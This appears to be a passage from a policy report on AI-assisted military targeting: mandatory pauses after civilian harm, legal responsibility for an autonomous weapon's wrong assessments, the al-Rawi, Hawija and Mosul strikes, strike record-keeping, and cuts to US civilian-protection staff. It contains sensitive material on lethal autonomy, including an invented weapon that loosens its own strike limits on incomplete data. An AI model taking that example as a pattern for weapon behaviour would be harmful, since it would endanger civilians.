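Hudson wants Congress to require a pause, an independent review and a public explanation whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The pause would apply to the relevant system in comparable missions. He cites Red Cross advice to retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

The main argument for making suspension mandatory is that a commander in the middle of a campaign has strong reasons not to pause, and software faults can recur quickly. Suppose a fault shared by every weapon in a fleet harms civilians in one in ten strikes, and the fleet makes 20 strikes a day. If the force waits 19 days, as long as the US military took to admit its mistake in Kabul, it will harm civilians in about 38 more strikes. If it pauses after three hours, the expected number is 0.25.

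Hudson's proposal would suspend the AI system, but on current evidence the fault at Minab was in the target database. A pause covering only Maven would have left the same outdated entries available to planners working without it.

Commanders can object that they would lose the initiative. The opening days of an air campaign matter most, and an enemy whose launchers survive a two-day pause may fire them. This is a serious objection to stopping all strikes, but a much weaker one to a narrow pause. Suppose that 200 of the first 2,000 targets in Iran had records that nobody had checked recently, and that an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each with a new satellite image:

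200 targets × 15 minutes = 50 hours

Ten analysts could have finished the check in five hours while strikes on the other 1,800 targets continued. The number of old records may have been much higher, and some sites would have needed new images. But 50 analysts could have checked all 2,000 targets in ten hours.

For an autonomous weapon, the pause could also be partial. The weapon would lose its authority to attack without human approval, but people could still approve individual strikes with it after the extra check. Kabul and Minab show that human approval alone is not enough, so the check has to address the suspected fault.

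A second objection is that enemies would stage harm to trigger a pause, or put more civilians at risk so that real harm triggers one. Armed groups already do both for propaganda, and a published rule would give them a military reason too. A narrow pause reduces the incentive, because a false report of a bombed clinic would stop only one kind of attack in one area. The force could also end some pauses within hours, for example with a new image showing that a house reportedly flattened by a bomb is intact. A claim that supposed fighters were civilians takes far longer to check, so some false claims would still succeed.

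The hardest objection to suspending strikes is that it could endanger a force's own troops. A sensible rule would still allow an air strike when soldiers under fire call for one, even after a mistake in another province. There is a precedent for this exception. In June 2012, an air strike killed 18 civilians in Logar province, Afghanistan. General John Allen, the international force's commander, then restricted air strikes on homes to cases where troops had no other way to defend themselves. This was a lasting restriction rather than a pause, but it shows that a commander could limit one kind of strike on one kind of target during a war.

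Central Command called the Kabul strike self-defence too, because it believed that a car bomb was on its way to the airport. If "self-defence" includes any predicted attack, the exception will cover many of the hurried strikes in which mistakes are most likely. Limiting the exception to troops already under attack would prevent this. But if there had been a bomb in Ahmadi's car, a force under such a pause would have had to stop it another way, such as by closing the airport gates or blocking the road.

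## Who answers for a wrong assessment, and what records that takes

An investigation can establish why civilians died without settling who has to answer for their deaths. Suppose an air force uses an autonomous weapon against workshops in a town. The weapon correctly forecasts a 10 percent chance that a strike will harm civilians, but it updates that forecast from its own incomplete video record. After 200 strikes, the video has shown harm in only two, so the weapon lowers its forecast to 1 percent. It may attack without human approval when the forecast is below 2 percent, and its next bomb kills five members of a family in the house across the alley. Investigators then visit the earlier sites and find that 20 of the 200 strikes harmed civilians.

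No court appears to have judged a case like this. States wrote the relevant law for human decisions, and people planned the strikes in the real cases below, in one case perhaps with decision-support software.

### Guilt, state responsibility and payment

The family's relatives could ask for three different things:

| | Who answers | What somebody must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | A person | That this person committed or took part in a crime, with the required intent or knowledge | Punishment |
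| State responsibility | The state | That people acting for the state broke international law | A duty to repair the harm |
| Voluntary amends | The state, if it chooses | That its attack harmed a civilian | An apology, money, medical care or repairs |

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A state answers for any breach of the law of war by its agents, but only certain serious breaches are war crimes. Amends don't require a breach. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, point out that amends are often the only redress available to victims, because militaries rarely admit wrongdoing and reparation for unlawful attacks is rare.

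Officers can also face military discipline, and can lose a command for neglecting a duty even if they committed no war crime. But discipline is far from certain even when people made every decision, as in the Kabul strike of 2021, for which the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

### What each person must have known or done

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a commander who attacks a military target commits a war crime if they know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The commander in the example believed the risk was 1 percent, so a prosecutor would probably fail. The case would be stronger if the commander had read hospital reports of earlier deaths and kept using the weapon, but they would still have known only that some strikes were harming civilians. Bo and colleagues explain that lawyers still disagree about whether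 recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is enough for a war crime. Failing to take precautions is not an international crime in itself.

Commanders can also be guilty for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. That doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. It could apply if the commander ignored a crime by the operator.

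An operator can be held responsible for a wrong assessment only if they had both a reason to intervene and a chance to do so. An operator who saw children enter the house two minutes before the attack and did nothing would bear serious responsibility, but one who had a minute to veto a strike that took three minutes to check would not. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in the second operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because they are blamed for the system's failure despite having had little control over it.

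The developer's responsibility depends largely on what it disclosed. If the company tested the damage assessor only on open ground and said so, the air force took the risk of using it in a town. If the company hid bad results, it would be far more culpable, although Bo and colleagues find it unclear when a developer's conduct amounts to taking part in a war crime. A civil claim would face other obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The family's claim could therefore depend on a test report, which the family would probably never see.

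The reviewing authority approved the weapon and let it loosen its own limits. If the officials did this without knowing how much harm the weapon's assessments missed, they probably made the worst mistake in the case, because every later decision relied on their approval. The mistake is also unlikely to be a crime. The officials would have a good defence if they had required site visits and the unit had skipped the visits without telling them.

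The state cannot shift responsibility to the software, but the family would still have to show a breach. The state could argue that the workshop was a lawful target and that five deaths were not excessive. The family's best argument would be that the air force failed to take feasible precautions before it trusted the new forecast. If the air force had visited 20 of the 200 sites, chosen at random, it would have had about a 60 percent chance of finding two or more harmful strikes, compared with 1 percent if the weapon's record had been complete.

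Most likely, no court convicts anyone, the state disputes the breach, and the family receives money only if the state offers it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In a 2007 paper called *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that this kind of outcome makes some autonomous weapons impermissible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths.
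2. If a highly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its programmer, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, because the weapon makes choices that the programmer could not predict or control. This holds at least if the programmer was open about the weapon's limits.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
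5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

The usual objection is to the third and fourth steps. A haulage firm that never tests its brakes is to blame for a crash caused by brake failure, even if it could not have predicted which lorry would fail. Officials who let a weapon loosen its limits without checking its casualty findings likewise made a culpable choice before the weapon chose anything, even if they did not foresee the deaths of this particular family.

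Sparrow anticipated part of this when he considered treating the commander as someone who accepts the risks of an inaccurate weapon, such as long-range artillery. He thought this became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. His objection has some force for a machine that forms its own aims, but much less for the weapon in the example, which followed an update rule that people wrote and approved.

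The reply covers only careless deployment. If the air force had tested the weapon on 59 harmful strikes without a miss, used it only in similar places and kept checking, and it still killed the family, nobody might be to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that such deaths can be acceptable if the risk is low enough and fairly distributed, which makes those who set the tolerated failure rate responsible for that choice. Sparrow's first step also looks too strong here, because careful soldiers sometimes kill civilians by mistake and few people conclude that all war is unjust. But no armed force has published a test like this, so the careless case is more relevant for now.

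Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a legal version of the argument. It finds obstacles both to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they can't understand and to suing programmers and developers. The reply to Sparrow identifies people who deserve blame, but a court still needs a law that applies to them and evidence of what they knew.

### When "no harm" becomes an excuse

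The law judges commanders on what they knew or should have known, so a "no harm" finding is useful as a defence. The commander in the example can truthfully say that 198 of 200 assessments found no harm and that the forecast was 1 percent. The weapon missed 18 harmful strikes, which is why the commander seems to have had no cause for concern.

An assessor that detects more harm gives commanders more warnings, and they would have to explain any they ignored. A force worried about liability could therefore prefer a worse assessor, unless failing to look for harm also counts against it.

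Relying on a finding of no harm would be unreasonable in any of these situations:

- People could have been indoors, and the strike video was the only source.
- Nobody had measured how much harm the system misses in that kind of place.
- A hospital, residents or a monitoring group had reported casualties, and nobody had compared the reports with the finding.
- The model that made the finding had also identified the target.

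The first is enough in the example, because a clear result from video alone barely lowers the chance of harm and can't justify a forecast of 1 percent. The Afghan detection figures have been public for years, so officials who approve such a system can't easily claim they had no warning. Reliance would be more reasonable after a strike on a radar in an empty desert, if cameras had watched the site for hours and nobody had come near it.

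### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American troops. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), his family needed two days to gather his remains.

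Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision from Project Maven had helped to identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi two years later, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the second statement is right, the first is only weak evidence that AI was not used, because nobody can look it up.

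The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) adds that Central Command found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, concluded that the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace where its information came from. A more charitable reading is that the records exist but nobody had linked them to Moore's general remark, and an outsider can't tell which is true.

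None of this shows that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The software may have identified the car correctly, and the failure may have been that nobody noticed a man walking up to it. The software may also have had no part in this strike. An investigator would need to know what the software marked, what the analysts saw, and when, to choose between these explanations. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and reports that none so far has examined the targeting technology.

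The official account of the casualties also changed. The Independent reports that in late 2024 the military considered it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, while a report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man. The family received a two-line letter of condolence, dated January 2025, that did not explain the strike or accept responsibility for it. The family says it received no payment from the United States.

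### What to record for each strike

Each entry in a useful record answers a question that somebody would otherwise have to guess at:

| Entry | In the invented case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The version after the update, with a 2 percent limit | Was this the weapon that the officials approved? |
| Inputs | Original video, images and occupancy figures, each with its date | Could anyone have known about the family? |
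| Forecast | 1 percent, lowered from 10 | Should the commander have doubted it? |
| Finding | For each earlier strike, what the weapon saw, and that nobody called a hospital | Did anyone look for people indoors? |
| Later corrections | Each new report or visit, with its date and the reason for any change | When did the air force learn of the harm, and what did it do then? |
| Names | Who approved the weapon, the strike or its limits, each finding and the new forecast, and when | Who could have said no? |

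The record of the change in forecast also needs to list the 200 findings behind it. If investigators later correct one of those findings, they can use the list to find every forecast that relied on it. Without the list, an officer could correct the record for one house while the weapon kept using a forecast based on the mistake.

Recording the alternatives that people rejected, such as a smaller bomb or a later attack, would help investigators. CNA's *Preparing For Civilian Harm Mitigation And Response In Large-Scale Combat Operations* draws on more than 2,000 real cases and identifies four general types of failure: poor communication or command, poor understanding of the civilians in an area, biased or false assumptions, and failure to explore ways of reducing the harm. Investigators can hardly detect the last type if the record contains only the chosen option.

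Corrections should leave the original entry intact, and someone outside the unit should keep a copy of the record. Otherwise, the unit could replace "no harm seen" with "unresolved" after a journalist calls and hide its original assessment.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. Twenty minutes of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 0.75 gigabytes, so for the 13,500 strikes assumed earlier for the war with Iran:

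13,500 × 0.75 GB ≈ 10,000 GB, or about 10 terabytes

That fits on one large hard drive. Sharper video, or hours of footage from before each strike, could take a few hundred terabytes, which is still a small amount for an armed force to store. Labelling the software's part in a strike should also be feasible. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, already has a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI.

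Secrecy is a better objection, because these records would reveal how a force finds its targets. That is a good reason to keep most of them classified for a time, but not to withhold them from an inspector with a security clearance or to keep no records. Bo and colleagues think digital logs and audits could make some investigations easier than they are for human decisions, though they say the practical effect is not well understood.

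### Hawija and a partner's assessment

Sometimes the records exist, but another country holds them. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The strike was planned within the American-led coalition, which supplied the intelligence and the collateral damage estimate. A Dutch officer could veto Dutch strikes, but had little independent information to base a refusal on. The American estimation method doesn't cover secondary explosions, so an estimate could be low without accounting for the main danger of bombing this target.

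*Ten years after Hawija*, a timeline by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, shows that the pilots saw the damage at once and reported suspected collateral damage. The defence ministry learned the same morning that civilians had probably been hurt. On 15 June the defence minister received a report in which Central Command called up to 74 deaths "credible". The minister did not tell parliament, and the Dutch public learned the truth from journalists in 2019.

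An independent commission under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025. It mainly concluded that the Netherlands had lacked intelligence and knowingly taken risks. It also found that the defence minister had misinformed parliament. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) gives one example. The minister had told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks, but according to the commission the pilot had no say.

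Lost footage then turned up. In a letter about it, the commission (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija) describes a clear daytime recording showing the whole industrial zone gone and part of the nearest residential district destroyed. The commission kept its main conclusion but sharpened several others. In a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one MP complained that this essential video had been missing for ten years. Anyone who had watched it in 2015 would have known that the damage went far beyond the factory.

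The Dutch government also distinguished responsibility from liability. In 2020 the defence minister said the Netherlands was "responsible but not liable" for Hawija because the factory was a legitimate target, so it owed no individual compensation. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the minister contrasted this with a strike on a private home in Mosul, where the target had turned out not to be legitimate and the state had to pay damages. The government apologised for Hawija in March 2025. It had already funded community projects, but the commission called these "too little, too late", according to PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*.

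*Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), a Dutch inquiry into another strike, found that the Netherlands had again depended on its partners' intelligence, as it had at Hawija. The target was lawful on the information available at the time, but civilians lived in the building, and planners had wrongly treated two adjoining buildings as one. The ministry has since said it will decide in advance how old the intelligence for a strike may be.

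A state that uses an ally's assessment software would be in much the same position. It would answer for the deaths, but it could not check the software's forecast or finding without the inputs. It could demand access to those inputs before joining the operation, or send its own investigators to a sample of its strikes. If the ally refuses both, the state should treat a finding of "no harm" as unverified.

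### What remains of the American civilian harm programme

The United States had started to build institutions that could check such findings. In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. Congress required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which made assessing civilian harm a standing duty. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict notes that work on the instruction began under the first Trump administration.

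The programme was slow even before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. It also found that the plan's steering committee did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024 and had not met since.

In February 2025, officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the centre, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then the centre had lost its funding and shrunk from 40 people to nine. The Intercept reports that those nine are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that the number of specialists across the Pentagon and its commands fell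 from more than 150 to about two dozen.

Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats constrain those who fight, but senior commanders did not see the civilian-protection programme that way. For *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) obtained a poll of top commanders about the programme's future. Rose told Fadel that all of them rejected the cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs. A proposal to restore the staff to about 70 was awaiting Hegseth's signature at the end of August.

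These numbers matter for anyone who wants a person to check a machine's findings. If the strikes in Iran needed 27,000 hours of review, as estimated earlier, and the specialists did nothing else, it would take them this long:

| Specialists | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 9, at the centre now | 18 months |
| 24, in the whole programme now | 7 months |
| 70, as proposed | 10 weeks |
| 150, before the cuts | 5 weeks |

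The laws and the instruction remain in force. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with them and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy did not agree that a plan was needed, and the Joint Staff says the Pentagon is still meeting its legal obligations.

Outsiders can still collect names, videos and hospital records, but they need someone inside to compare this evidence with the strike log and the machine's finding. The data platform that lost its funding would have helped with that. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). If the Pentagon's AI assistant drafts an assessment reporting no harm, that assessment could easily go unchallenged. Restoring 70 posts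 would help if the new staff can open the strike records and investigate the most serious cases.
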